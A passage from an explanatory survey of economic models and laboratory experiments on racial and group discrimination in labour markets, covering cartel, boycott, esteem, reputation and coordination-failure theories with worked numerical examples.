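If only half of the workers train, the planner has to sort them by test result and mistakenly assigns some untrained people to complex work. If everyone trains, this doesn't happen, but half the workers do simple work that requires no training. Training one group and giving it all the complex work avoids both problems.

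The planner must also set wages that make people willing to train. In the trained group, he can pay nothing for a low result and 0.75 for a high one. Two-thirds of trained workers get a high result, so their average pay is 0.5. Training raises a worker's expected pay by 0.25, which is more than it costs anyone. Fang and Moro's survey gives the wage for a high result as 3/2, but when everyone trains, total wages would then be 1, twice what the economy produces. A wage of 3/4 makes total wages equal output.

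The untrained group receives 0.5 each, whatever their results. Members for whom training would have cost 0.1 are 0.1 better off than if everyone had trained, and nobody expects to be worse off. So equal treatment is Pareto-worse than this kind of exclusion, even though the planner cares about everyone equally.

The example doesn't justify actual discrimination. The planner pays the excluded group as much as the other, which no firm has a reason to do. A competitive market couldn't reproduce the result. If employers knew that an entire group had trained, they would ignore its members' test results and pay them all alike, so nobody with a cost of 0.1 would train. The argument also doesn't depend on race, since the planner could divide people by whether their birthdays fall on odd or even dates. Fang and Moro explain that if the two tasks don't complement each other, the planner can gain from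 unequal treatment only by taking resources from the group he leaves untrained.

### When employers gain by choosing the same group

In Basu's model, an employer who needs a gardener and a lender both benefit directly when they favour the same group. Someone who gets the loan can buy seed and fertilizer and so does better work in the garden, and someone with the gardening job is more likely to repay the loan. The employer and the lender each get a payoff of 2 if they pick the same person and 1 if they pick different people, though neither knows why the payoffs differ.

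There are two white and two black workers. If both employers choose at random from all four, they pick the same person a quarter of the time, and each expects 1.25. If both choose only from the white workers, they pick the same person half the time, and each expects 1.50. If one chooses only from the white workers and the other only from the black workers, they never pick the same person, and each gets 1.

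Each employer therefore does best by favouring whichever group the other favours. If both returned to hiring without regard to race, both would lose and total output would fall. This reverses the original claim that discrimination leaves employers collectively worse off.

The smaller the favoured group, the more often the employers choose the same person. With *m* people in the group, each employer expects 1 + 1/*m*, so by this logic everyone should hire the same individual. Basu replies that people can't keep track of that many separate reputations, so they fall back on a few large groups. His explanation is plausible where employers don't know one another. But if the lender could ask who had the gardening job, both employers would get 2 without needing to know anyone's race. References and credit records provide this kind of information in real markets, and where they work well, employers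 gain less from using group identity.

### When employers gain by dividing workers

All the gains so far come from producing more or from reserving the better jobs for one group. In Roemer's *Divide and Conquer* (1979), employers gain at the expense of both groups of workers. Wages in this model come from bargaining instead of competition, and racial tension in a mixed workforce makes workers less united. Suppose a firm has 100 to divide, and a united workforce could win 60 of it but a divided one only 45. White workers may then earn more than black workers but less than they would have if both groups had bargained together.

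Employers and workers have opposed interests in this theory, so exclusion isn't a failure of cooperation among employers. Black and white workers do fail to cooperate, and both groups lose as a result. This would be a prisoner's dilemma only if each group gained by refusing to stand with the other, whatever the other did, but Roemer attributes the disunity to workers' psychology. The theory is also more about unequal pay within mixed firms than about refusals to hire. An employer who turned away every black applicant would have no racial division to exploit, unless he kept those applicants in reserve as strikebreakers.

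Becker's followers would expect a rival to exploit any such gap in wages, but Roemer concluded that market forces can't undo the arrangement, because bargaining sets the wage. In *The divide-and-conquer and employer/employee models of discrimination*, Mason (1992) showed that a related model from the economist Michael Reich is mathematically the same as Arrow's model of a prejudiced employer who cares about both profits and the racial mix of his workforce. Mason thought both models were flawed because of their conventional account of competition. This criticism doesn't directly apply to Roemer's version, but a theory in which employers profit from division needs a reason why no competitor offers the workers a better deal. White workers gain from exclusion in Moro and Norman's model but lose from division in Roemer's.

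### Whether efficiency can settle the matter

Cain (1984), in *The Economic Analysis of Labor Market Discrimination*, looked for the losses of output that theories of discrimination implied and found few. If discrimination comes from people's tastes, and economists take tastes as given, an employer who pays extra to avoid black workers is buying something he wants. In the theory, this is no more wasteful than paying extra for a nicer office. Cain allowed for exceptions, such as collusion, and tests of workers' abilities that would benefit more people than those who paid for them. But he wrote that "something is amiss", because the economists he knew all believed that discrimination held its victims back without an equal gain to anyone else, and their theories didn't explain why.

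Many of the models in which low expectations come true or employers stop learning were published after Cain's survey, and they account for some of the missing losses. Autor (2026), in *Discrimination and Misallocation, 'A Roy-Fréchet' Approach*, separates the immediate harm to a rejected applicant from the wider harm to victims' skills and performance. An estimate for a whole economy has to include both kinds of harm.

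A more basic objection is that none of this shows whether exclusion is wrong. If efficiency includes the satisfaction of prejudiced people, exclusion becomes more efficient the more they hate the group they exclude. A Pareto comparison is no better guide, because it can't count against exclusion if ending it would lose even one favoured worker a raise, however many people exclusion keeps out of work. Someone who thinks it unjust to deny a person a job because of race has no reason to reconsider on learning that output is 17% higher in Moro and Norman's example. Cain accepted this limit on his subject, writing that economists as such can't say why the law should forbid employers to choose by colour but let them choose by physical attractiveness.

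The economist William Spriggs, as reported by Quartz, saw the concept of statistical discrimination as a remnant of the racism of the profession's founders, because it presents bigoted beliefs as conclusions from observed differences between groups. His criticism applies most to the version of Phelps's model that simply assumes one group is less productive, and less to the work of Coate and Loury or Gu and Norman, who assume identical groups and ask how employers could come to treat them differently.

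The best defence of the efficiency argument is that it can persuade people whom the moral argument doesn't. Someone who believes that employers may hire whomever they like might still vote for a training subsidy that would make employers richer, and the California statute appeals to employers' interests as well as workers'. But this support depends on whether exclusion lowers output. A voter who cared only about output would have to favour exclusion in Moro and Norman's example and in Basu's. Basu would give up some output for fairness, and he advises supporters of affirmative action not to promise that it will cost nothing.

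## Models in which exclusion is enforced by punishing those who break it

Nobody has to enforce exclusion in Basu's model, but in a cartel each member gains by defecting, which here means hiring from the excluded group. In the earlier cartel game, an employer who defects alone makes 3 instead of 2.

Roithmayr reports that neoclassical economists dismiss cartel theories of discrimination because they expect members to cheat and the cartel to collapse. Two employers might deter each other by threatening to end the exclusion after the first defection. Hundreds of employers can't easily do this, because one firm's defection hardly affects the others, and they would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat. A large cartel needs a penalty that falls only on the defector. In the cartel game, any penalty above 1 would be enough, because a firm that defected alone would then earn less than 2.

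### Boycotts

In the economist George Akerlof's account of caste systems, as McAdams summarizes it, people who took no part in a forbidden transaction punish whoever made it. They may refuse to buy from him, sell to him or work for him, and they may treat people who fail to enforce the rule the same way. An employer who is indifferent to caste then obeys the rule to protect the rest of his business.

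In Akerlof's model, a boycott can deter employers from breaking a caste rule even if only some people join it. An employer who breaks the rule can still trade with people who don't care about caste, but finding them costs money. Suppose a firm makes 100 trades a year and spends 10 on approaching each potential partner. If a fifth of potential partners boycott rule-breakers, a firm that breaks the rule needs 1.25 approaches per trade on average, so it spends 1,250 a year instead of 1,000. It will obey the rule unless hiring excluded workers saves it more than 250 a year. If half of potential partners join the boycott, the saving must exceed 1,000.

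The arithmetic is the same as in Black's model, where prejudiced employers lengthen black workers' search for jobs, but here the extra cost falls on the employer who would have hired them. He also bargains from a weaker position, because he loses more than his partner would by walking away from a deal.

Epstein objected that a boycott works only if boycotters keep their intentions secret, and that a firm could advertise its willingness to deal with the excluded group. McAdams replied that even if the firm can recognize boycotters instantly, it has fewer willing partners nearby and takes longer to find one. Boycotters could also learn from the advertising which firms to avoid. His reply is stronger for a small town than for a city, where a firm may have more partners than it needs even after a fifth of them drop out.

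Opponents of discrimination can boycott too. If another tenth of potential partners refuse to deal with firms that obey the rule, obeying it costs a firm about 111 a year in extra searching, and the net penalty for breaking it falls from 250 to 139. McAdams thought the side with more people and money would usually win, which in the United States meant white people who favoured discrimination, unless enough other whites joined the opposition.

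In the boycott, excluded workers lose jobs, employers lose cheap labour and boycotters lose profitable trades. If nobody values the caste rule for its own sake, everyone could be better off without it, and the caste system is a coordination failure. It is a cartel only if members of the higher caste get something in return.

### Who pays for the punishment?

The economist Jennifer Roback pointed out that the boycotters in Akerlof's model lose nothing by punishing. Real boycotters give up favorable trades, so they may prefer to leave the boycotting to others.

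Suppose 100 white customers would each lose 1 by avoiding a shop that hires black staff. Each customer's boycott helps exclusion last, which is worth 0.05 to each of the 100. A boycotter therefore loses 1 and gains 0.05, while the group as a whole gains 5. The customers face a prisoner's dilemma, because these numbers meet the earlier condition *b* < *c* < *nb* (0.05 < 1 < 5). Cooperating here means punishing an employer who hires fairly. If the customers all act selfishly, they keep shopping there and the exclusion ends.

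Roback's own solution was that people enjoy conforming to a norm and knowing that others conform to it. An employer may be pleased, for example, that black workers are being kept "in their place". McAdams objected that she assumed this pleasure without explaining where it came from.

McAdams explained discrimination by the desire for esteem. Strangers judge people partly by visible traits, so anyone who shares a trait benefits if its standing rises. One way to raise it is to lower the standing of people without the trait. Turning down a profitable deal with them is an effective insult because it is costly and so can't be mistaken for self-interest. In Becker's model a prejudiced employer gives up profit to avoid people he dislikes, while in McAdams's he does so to gain status.

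Whites could still free ride on other whites' investments, but McAdams argued that they prevent this by giving esteem to those who contribute and withholding it from those who don't. In the example, a customer will join the boycott if it earns him esteem that he values at more than 0.95. McAdams (2009), in *Richard Epstein and Discrimination Law*, notes that people need not give up anything to esteem someone, because they don't entirely choose whom they think well of.

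This is easiest to imagine in a small group of friends, and whites are not a small group. McAdams gave three reasons why the method might still work:

- In a small town, all the whites may know one another, at least by reputation.
- Some whites have so few other sources of status that they would discriminate whatever other whites did.
- Most people belong to several social circles, so a circle that insists on discrimination can put pressure on its neighbours.

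The theory therefore predicts more discrimination in small towns and among low-status whites.

McAdams's main evidence is the Jim Crow South, where state laws and custom enforced segregation until the 1960s. Whites employed black maids and nannies in their homes but refused to work beside black people as equals. They called black employees by their first names, made them use the back door and punished whites who broke these customs. If whites had simply disliked contact with black people, they would not have let black nannies raise their children. This is good evidence that status mattered, but weaker evidence that esteem alone could have made employers comply with segregation, because the law and the threat of violence also enforced it.

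McAdams added that biased beliefs make a cartel easier to maintain. An employer who has persuaded himself that black workers are unreliable doesn't notice the profit he could make by hiring them, so he isn't tempted to cheat.

In this theory, white people gain status at black people's expense. A poor white worker may gain the most status, while a white employer gives up the most profit.

### Guilt as a penalty

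Boycotts and gossip work only if someone finds out about the defection. Roithmayr argues that racial identity can deter cheating even when nobody is watching, because someone who thinks of himself as a loyal white person feels guilt or shame if he defects and pride if he doesn't. Her examples include white homeowners' associations in Chicago, whose members had to turn down profitable sales to black buyers to keep up everyone's property values.

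If an employer in the cartel game feels guilt that lowers his payoff by 1.5 whenever he hires from the excluded group, he does better by excluding the group whatever his rival does, and the cartel is stable. When his rival excludes the group, he gets 2 by excluding it too and 1.5, instead of 3, by hiring from it. When his rival hires from the group, he gets 0 by excluding it and −0.5 by hiring from it too.

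This is hard to distinguish from prejudice in Becker's model, except that Becker's employers earn less because of it, while Roithmayr's earn more as long as enough of them share it. She cites an estimate by the economist Lester Thurow that discrimination was worth $15.5 billion to American whites as of 1960. Thurow's model assumes that whites act as a monopolist, so the estimate isn't evidence that they did.

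An employer who doesn't feel guilt still makes 3 by hiring alone, and if there are enough employers like him, the cartel still has a problem with defection. Roithmayr also lists public law, private contracts and social pressure as ways of stopping defectors.

### Refusing others for fear of being refused

In *Spontaneous Discrimination*, Pȩski and Szentes (2013) answer Roback's question without assuming that people want esteem or feel guilt. People in their model care only about money, and they punish a rule-breaker because dealing with him would get them punished too.

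In the model, people meet in random pairs, and chance decides which one is the employer. If the employer hires the worker, the worker earns a fixed wage and the employer gains an amount that varies between meetings but is always positive. If nobody knew anything about anyone's past, every employer would hire every worker.

People can see a potential worker's physical colour, black or white, and his social colour, also black or white, which is a rough record of the people he has hired. If an employer hires the worker, the employer's social colour may switch to the worker's physical or social colour. If he refuses, it may switch to his own physical colour.

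Suppose four-fifths of people are white, everyone has one meeting a month, the wage is 10 and the employer's gain averages 1. An employer's social colour is updated in half of his meetings as employer. When he has hired someone, the update is equally likely to copy the worker's physical or social colour. Black employers hire everyone. The table uses Pȩski and Szentes's formulas, with the future discounted at 5% a year, to show how white employers behave in a discriminatory equilibrium.

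| Worker's physical colour | Worker's social colour | Chance that hiring him turns a white employer's social colour black | Expected cost to the employer | Chance that he hires the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| White | Black | 25% | 3.85 | 2% |
| Black | White | 25% | 3.85 | 2% |
| Black | Black | 50% | 7.70 | 0.05% |

The expected costs are based on the wages a white person loses when his social colour turns black. He is the worker in half of his meetings, and four-fifths of the employers he meets are white. White employers now turn him down 98% of the time, so he loses about 3.9 a month. His social colour is updated every four months on average, so he loses about 15.4 in total. A 50% chance of that loss has an expected cost of 7.70, and a 25% chance has an expected cost of 3.85.

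No white employer can do better by changing his behaviour alone. If he hires a black worker whose social colour is black, he gains 1 on average but loses 7.70. Failing to punish a white person who has broken the rule brings the same average gain but a loss of 3.85. He makes an exception only when the gain from a particular hire is unusually large. Punishing a rule-breaker means giving up a profitable hire, but he would lose more by not punishing.

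The cost of hiring a black worker whose social colour is black, *x*, must satisfy

*x* = *Kw*(1 − e^(−*x*/2))

Here *w* is the white share of the population, and *K*, which is 9.84 in this example, is the wage after a small reduction for impatience. The term in brackets is the chance that a white employer rejects a white worker whose social colour is black. The equation has two solutions, 7.70 and 0. If nobody punishes rule-breakers, nobody loses anything by breaking the rule, and hiring everyone is also an equilibrium.

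Everyone in the example is better off in that colour-blind equilibrium. Discrimination lowers a white person's earnings per meeting from about 5.5 to 5.4, because he gives up profitable hires and gets nothing in return. It lowers a black person's earnings from 5.5 to about 1.6. The discriminatory equilibrium is therefore a coordination failure, even though its members enforce it as strictly as a cartel would.

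Employers who reach the better equilibrium may not stay there. If white employers who had ignored colour started to act as if hiring a black worker cost them 0.1, the resulting discrimination would make the true cost 0.38. Each time they adjusted to the true cost, it would rise again, to 1.4, then 3.9 and eventually 7.7. In a 2011 version of the paper, Pȩski and Szentes proved that the colour-blind equilibrium is unstable in this way whenever their conditions for discrimination hold. They imagined a Southern town where only members of the Ku Klux Klan are prejudiced, but other white employers turn away black applicants for fear of the Klan's punishment.

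Other theorists are more hopeful about the very long run. Onuchic describes a bargaining model by Robert Axtell and colleagues in which people learn from past encounters and occasionally act at random. Equal shares are the stable outcome, but a discriminatory norm can last a very long time before random actions end it.

A large group can enforce exclusion more easily than a small one, because its members depend more on one another for work. With the numbers above, an employer's average gain from a hire is 1. Whites can sustain discrimination if that gain is below about 3.9, but Black employers could do the same to whites only if it were below 0.98.

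The fixed wage is an important limitation. If black workers could accept less, more white employers would hire them, more whites would have a black social colour, and Pȩski and Szentes expect that the stigma would weaken. Their preliminary work suggested that discrimination would survive as long as the wage couldn't fall to zero. They also suggest subsidizing employers who hire workers of the other colour. But in their equations the stigma doesn't depend on how many people carry it, so the subsidy in this example would have to reach 7.70 per hire before white employers hired every black worker. Hiding employers' hiring records would work better, because nobody could then punish them.

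Pȩski and Szentes cite a 1952 study of coal miners in West Virginia as evidence that people adjust their prejudice to their audience. White miners sat next to black miners on the company's buses but refused to sit next to the same men on interstate buses. This fits the model, though it also fits McAdams's theory about esteem.

Some similar models are closer to real cartels, in that the favoured group does gain. Dewan and Wolton (2026), in *A political economy of social discrimination*, also study employers who fear becoming associated with a minority. If the minority consists mostly of workers rather than employers, discrimination gives majority workers better jobs or pay but shrinks the economy. Politicians then have a reason to propose symbolic measures against the minority, because these can set off discrimination that benefits most voters. Onuchic describes another model, by Yann Bramoullé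 and Sanjeev Goyal, in which a group can gain by dealing only with its own members, even if it passes over better-qualified outsiders.

### Did violence do the work?

Epstein doubted that social pressure could explain much of this. In *The Status-Production Sideshow* (1995), his reply to McAdams, he wrote that "[c]oercion is always the main event; status production is the side show." He asked why the defenders of Jim Crow had resorted to violence if they could have controlled others by vilifying them. He argued that no modern group that gives up violence has kept up anything like the South's caste system. He did not expect the old system to return if Congress repealed the federal ban on employment discrimination, because violence would still be illegal.

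McAdams answered that he had never claimed norms alone could produce Jim Crow. People use violence as well as contempt because it gets more people to obey, but a good deal of discrimination can still occur without violence. He also thought Epstein was too confident that the law would prevent violence, since no state has ever fully stopped people from using it to enforce their own rules. In 2009, McAdams wrote that neither had persuaded the other.

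They agreed that whites punished other whites, but disagreed about how much discrimination would survive if the only punishment were social. Theory can't settle this. In the cartel game, a penalty of 1.1 deters defection as well as a beating does when the profit from defecting is 1, but if the profit rises to 5, contempt may not be enough to deter it. McAdams accepted that norms may break down when economic conditions change, and cited the rising skills of black workers, which made it more expensive to exclude them. The record of Southern businesses under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is a better test than anything in the exchange.

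The disagreement also affects the choice of remedy. Cooter, like Epstein, expected competition to gradually reduce discrimination. As McAdams describes Cooter's view, Southern whites acted as a cartel whose norms probably worked only because segregation laws supported them. If so, repealing those laws and protecting defectors from violence should end most of the discrimination. McAdams thought this would be true if whites had wanted only money, but that a cartel that seeks status and rewards its members with esteem can survive without help from the law.

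Cooter suggested prohibiting such a cartel, which a government could do by punishing the people who organize boycotts. The government could also undermine it by making defection more profitable. In the boycott example, a contract worth more than 250 a year would win over an otherwise indifferent employer. For achieving diversity, Cooter preferred transferable rights to quotas, and he thought that some existing discrimination laws needlessly stifled businesses. *Antitrust and Race* (2023) takes the comparison with cartels more literally and proposes antitrust law as a remedy, because firms with market power can discriminate and pass on the cost through higher prices or lower pay.

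### Exclusion that helps partners trust each other

Some models treat each working relationship as a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams noted that people cooperate more readily with those they expect to meet again, so whites who share clubs and neighbourhoods find it easier to do business with one another than with black people they never see socially. Epstein agreed that this sustains discrimination but considered it efficient, since a worker who cheats his employer will also have to face him at church. McAdams replied that whether it is efficient depends on why the churches and clubs are segregated.

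In a 2006 model by Jan Eeckhout, which Onuchic describes in detail, segregation could help people cooperate even if they never met outside work. Two strangers meet and play a prisoner's dilemma, which they can repeat for as long as both stay. Either can leave at any time and find a new partner who knows nothing about the past. If new partners trusted each other at once, everyone would cheat and move on. Partners therefore start with a period in which neither cooperates, and having to repeat that period with someone new discourages them from leaving.

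Suppose each partner gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2. Each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, so cooperating forever is worth 10. If a new partnership starts with one cautious round, which earns nothing, it is worth 9. Cheating and starting again with someone new is worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, so partners cheat. With two cautious rounds, a new partnership is worth 8.1 and cheating is worth only 9.3, so partners keep cooperating once they have started.

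Now suppose there are two groups of equal size. Nobody dislikes the other group, but people from different groups never cooperate and part after one round. A cheater may have to meet several people before he finds someone from his own group. That makes cheating less attractive, so one cautious round is enough. Starting the search for a partner is now worth 8.18 instead of 8.10, so everyone is slightly better off under segregation.

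The result changes if the groups are unequal in size. If 80% of the people looking for partners belong to the majority, segregation raises the value of a search to 8.78 for the majority but lowers it to 7.14 for the minority. Minority members can trust each other from the first round because another partner would be so hard to find, but they spend too long searching for partners.

Even where segregation helps everyone, people could deter cheating without relying on group membership. New partners could toss a coin and part if it came up tails, which would work just as well as segregation between equal groups. Onuchic reports Eeckhout's reply that strangers rarely have such a coin available but can already see which group a person belongs to. This may explain how segregation could arise, but an employer who can check references has a better way to discourage cheating.

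### Why it can pay to cheat only the minority

*Opportunistic Discrimination* (Harbaugh and To, 2013) studies a one-sided prisoner's dilemma in which only the firm can cheat, whereas in Eeckhout's model both partners can. A worker first makes an investment he can't recover, such as learning skills useful only at that firm. The firm then either rewards him as promised or keeps all the gains. No court can enforce the promise, so the firm keeps it only if it has a reputation to protect.

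Suppose each investment produces 1, and a fair firm gives half of it to the worker. By cheating, the firm gains an extra 0.5 immediately. Three-quarters of the workers it meets belong to the majority, and it gives next period's profit 70% of the weight of this period's. If each group stops trusting the firm only when the firm cheats one of its own members, the firm compares the 0.5 with its future profit from that group:

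| Group that stops trusting the firm | Future profit lost | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 0.88 | No |
| Minority only | 0.29 | Yes |
| Both | 1.17 | No |

The firm therefore treats majority workers fairly but would cheat minority workers, who foresee this and stay away. This can happen even if the firm isn't prejudiced. Harbaugh and To's formulas imply that, with these numbers, it can happen at any firm that weights next period's profit at 57% to 80% of this period's. A less patient firm would cheat majority workers too if only they trusted it, and a more patient one has reason to treat even minority workers fairly.

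The minority loses its jobs, and the firm's average profit per period falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The majority neither gains nor loses. Exclusion is therefore Pareto-worse than an equilibrium in which all workers abandon a firm that cheats anyone. But the firm and the minority can't reach that equilibrium by themselves, because the majority would have to threaten a boycott on the minority's behalf and would gain nothing from doing so.

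Even if the majority made this threat, it might not carry it out. If a few firms really are prejudiced, majority workers who see a firm cheat a minority worker will probably conclude that it is prejudiced and won't cheat them. An unprejudiced firm can exploit this by cheating minority workers and appearing prejudiced. Harbaugh and To suggest that an employer might also insult the minority worker to assure majority workers that they won't be cheated next.

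In this model, small minorities are the most exposed to discrimination, whereas in Becker's model larger minorities fare worse. Harbaugh and To cite an American survey in which both men and women reported more sex discrimination in occupations where their own sex was in the minority. That fits their model, but people may also be quicker to notice or suspect discrimination when they are outnumbered.

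Legal protection can make discrimination worse if only the majority has access to it. Majority workers then depend less on the firm's reputation, so the prospect of losing the minority's trust deters fewer firms from cheating minority workers. Harbaugh and To find that the most effective penalty punishes firms for treating one group fairly while cheating the other. In the example, a fine of 0.25 for this would cut the firm's gain from cheating a minority worker to 0.25. The firm would lose 0.29 by cheating, so the minority could safely take the jobs.

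## Laboratory and survey experiments

Coate and Loury's model has some equilibria in which employers treat identical groups alike and others in which they favour one. Theory alone doesn't settle which will arise, so several economists have paid volunteers to play the game.

### Do identical groups drift apart?

Fryer, Goeree and Holt (2005), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, designed a classroom version where students play employers, purple workers or green workers. As in the model, workers choose whether to train, and employers see only a worker's colour and test result. The colours mean nothing, so any preference employers have for one must come from the game itself. According to Veconlab's *Statistical Discrimination*, which introduces an online version, classes commonly show no colour effect.

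De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, report that Fryer and colleagues found hardly any systematic discrimination. De Haan and colleagues suspected this was because each employer in that game considers only one applicant, whereas in most real hiring several people compete for the same job. To test this, they divided 144 students in Amsterdam into twelve groups, each with four employers, four green workers and four purple workers. Each group played for 50 rounds. An employer earned 60 points by hiring a trained worker, lost 40 by hiring an untrained one and got 20 by hiring nobody. A worker got 160 points with a job and 10 without, minus the cost of any training, which varied at random between 0 and 100. Trained workers had a 75% chance of a good test result and untrained workers a 25% chance.

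In six of the groups, employers met one worker at a time. In the other six, they met one worker of each colour and could hire only one. The table shows how often employers hired workers with good test results.

| | Favoured colour | Other colour |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant for the job | 99% | 96% |
| Two applicants for the job | 78% | 52% |
| Two applicants, both with good results | 66% | 26% |

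De Haan and colleagues chose which colour to call favoured after the experiment, so chance alone would produce a small gap like the one in the first row. The gap between competing applicants is much too large to be due to chance. In all six groups with competition, employers ended up consistently favouring one colour, and in five of those groups they did so from about the tenth round.

If green workers train slightly more often than purple ones, the difference hardly matters when there is only one applicant, because a good result is enough to get either hired. When two applicants both have good results, the employer has to choose between them, and a slight difference in their groups' records decides the choice, which gives workers of the losing colour less reason to train.

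The discrimination was only partial. Employers hired the disfavoured worker about 85% of the time when that worker was the only one with a good result. Ten of the 24 employers also showed little or no preference between two applicants with good results. This cost them about 10% of what they could have earned in those cases, but it gave workers of the disfavoured colour a reason to keep training. Those workers trained about half the time, although the standard theory predicted that they would stop completely.

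Employers in this game benefit from discrimination. The theory predicts that an employer makes 34.5 points a round if all employers treat the colours alike and 38.8 if they all ignore purple workers, because green workers then train more. A green worker's expected payoff rises from 53 to 76, and a purple worker's falls from 53 to 10. The groups' interests therefore conflict, but employers are not in a prisoner's dilemma. De Haan and colleagues suggest that discrimination might raise the total surplus when jobs are scarce, since it settles which workers should train. With their own payoffs, however, it lowers the expected total for the employer and the two workers from 140 points to 124, mainly because employers fill fewer jobs.

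Discrimination did not arise in the version of the experiment with one applicant at a time, where it would have been a coordination failure, as in Coate and Loury's model.

### Does a temporary subsidy have lasting effects?

A coordination failure may still last once it has started. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) deliberately started one among 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine. In their game, which has no test, the worker decides whether to train and the firm simultaneously decides whether to hire. Each gets 1,600 tokens if the worker trains and the firm hires, and 1,200 if neither happens. A firm that hires an untrained worker gets 400, and a trained worker who isn't hired gets 800. Training or hiring is therefore the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely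 to hire or train.

For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers more than green workers, and too much to ever be worthwhile for purple workers. Dianat and colleagues then made the costs equal, but over the next ten rounds firms still hired purple workers less often, and purple workers trained less. They next introduced a subsidy for each purple worker hired, varying its size and length, and then ran ten more rounds without it. The table gives the shares of green and purple workers that firms hired.

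| | 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 200 tokens for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 89% and 52% | 90% and 54% | 83% and 63% |
| During the subsidy | 73% and 70% | 72% and 86% | 69% and 85% |
| After the subsidy | 72% and 42% | 78% and 52% | 71% and 63% |

All three subsidies worked while they lasted, and discrimination came back when they ended. Dianat and colleagues see some lasting benefit from the 20-round subsidy because the hiring gap was smaller afterwards. This reading is generous, since firms hired 63% of purple workers both before and after the subsidy, and the gap shrank only because they hired fewer green workers. The share of purple workers who trained fell from 75% to 67%.

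Participants also reported what they expected the other side to do, which helps to explain the relapse. Dianat and colleagues calculated what share of purple workers firms would have hired during the subsidy with the same beliefs but no payment. The shares were 42%, 47% and 67%, in the order of the table's columns, close to those that firms did hire once the payments stopped. The subsidy had changed firms' hiring much more than their expectations. The experiment's display may have contributed to this, because it showed each colour's average over all earlier rounds, including those in which purple workers had good reason not to train.

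Employers may go back to excluding a group as soon as a policy ends because their beliefs change slowly, even if hiring the group would be more profitable. The firms in this experiment were in a coordination game. During the 20-round subsidy, 88% of purple workers trained. Had workers kept training at that rate, a firm would have averaged 1,456 tokens by hiring them without any subsidy, compared with 1,200 by turning them away. A return to exclusion therefore doesn't show by itself that employers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would gain by defecting.

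Dianat and colleagues cite a contrary result by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, whose participants trained more after a quota ended than while it was in force. The two games reward training differently. In the quota experiment, as in Coate and Loury's model, training helps a worker only in getting the job, so someone who is sure of the job has little reason to train. In Dianat and colleagues' game, training pays only once the worker is hired, so a better chance of a job makes training more attractive. Which game is more realistic depends on whether skilled workers earn more than unskilled ones once hired.

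### What favouritism earns and what it costs

Dickinson, Masclet and Peterle (2018), in *Discrimination as favoritism*, used one experiment to measure both parts of the claim: what an employer gains by favouring his own group, and what rejected workers then do to everyone else.

An experiment divided 192 students in Rennes into 24 societies of eight. The four members of each society who most often preferred comedies to dramas formed one group, and the other four formed another. Each group chatted for three minutes to choose a name, such as Atlantic or Baltic. In half of the societies, students then ranked one another as possible employees. The computer picked two employers, gave each the two highest-ranked people still available, and left two people unemployed with 5 units of money each. In the other half, who worked for whom was random.

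Employers paid each worker 16 or 32 units. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 4. Each level was worth 32 units to the employer, and each level above the first cost the worker 5 units, or 3 for the more productive workers in some societies.

Students strongly preferred their own group. On a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, they gave its members an average rank of 2.35 and outsiders 5.24. The gap narrowed when some workers were more productive than others, but it didn't disappear.

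This preference was profitable for employers. When rankings had decided who got the jobs, workers chose an average effort of 1.67 for an employer from their own group and 1.54 for an outsider. The difference is worth about 4 units per worker to the employer, or 8% of what an outsider's effort brings in. Workers chose an effort for every possible wage, so better pay doesn't explain the difference. An employer without group loyalty could therefore have earned more by hiring from his own group.

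The unemployed then learned that they could pay 1 unit to destroy other people's money, either 5 units belonging to a person of their choice or 2 units belonging to every employer and worker in their society. When chance had assigned the jobs, 9 of the 24 unemployed students destroyed a total of 104 units. When employers' rankings had determined who got the jobs, 13 of 24 destroyed a total of 149 units. The damage was also greater where at least one employer had put members of their own group in all three top places. People with jobs lost an average of 0.9 units if neither employer had done this, 2.7 if one had and 2.6 if both had.

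The evidence for revenge is weak because it comes from the choices of only 48 people, and several of the comparisons are only marginally significant. Favouritism wasn't the main cause of the destruction. The unemployed destroyed 54 units in the societies where all workers were equally productive and 199 in those where productivity differed. They also didn't clearly target members of the other group.

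Even taken at face value, these results don't describe a prisoner's dilemma among employers. An employer with two workers from his own group earned about 8 units more than one with two outsiders. By Dickinson and colleagues' figures, employers lost an average of 2.8 units to destruction by the unemployed when rankings had decided who worked and 1.6 when chance had, so favouritism cost them little more than 1 unit. Most employers practised it, and they still came out ahead. They would all have preferred random hiring only if the destruction had cost each of them several times as much.

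It did cost other people money. Workers lost money in the indiscriminate attacks, and the unemployed spent some of their 5 units on revenge. But the experiment leaves out what may be the largest harms of exclusion. Every society had four jobs, so favouritism could change who was unemployed but not how many people were, and nobody had skills to gain or lose.

People can also retaliate by discriminating more. In an experiment by Wicker, participants received fair or unfair tasks from a manager and later became managers themselves. Bad experiences with a manager from another ethnic group increased their own discrimination against workers from other groups by 78%. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise not have discriminated. Wicker found that they tended to interpret unfair treatment as discrimination in order to justify retaliating. The first manager doesn't bear the consequences,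 so this is an externality of the kind the claim requires, although the harm falls on workers and not clearly on other employers.

### When discrimination has a price

The employers in Amsterdam and Rennes could make money by discriminating, whereas employers in Becker's model would lose money. *Markets Reduce Discrimination* (Müller and Paetzel, 2021) tested how people behave when discriminating costs them money.

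In an experiment in Hamburg, researchers assigned 242 participants to groups based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In half of the sessions, six sellers set prices for identical goods and five buyers took turns to choose, knowing which group each seller belonged to. In the other half, participants faced the same choices, with the same amounts of money and group memberships, but the instructions described the choices as ways of dividing money and never mentioned buyers, sellers or prices.

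When the best offer came from the other group, 38% of participants in the neutral setting gave up money to choose someone from their own group, compared with 7% of buyers in the market.

The payoffs were identical, so the wording must have caused that difference, not competition. Müller and Paetzel conclude that thinking of the situation as a market made people care more about their own earnings and less about their group or equality. The effect was similar but smaller in an online version with residents of two German cities.

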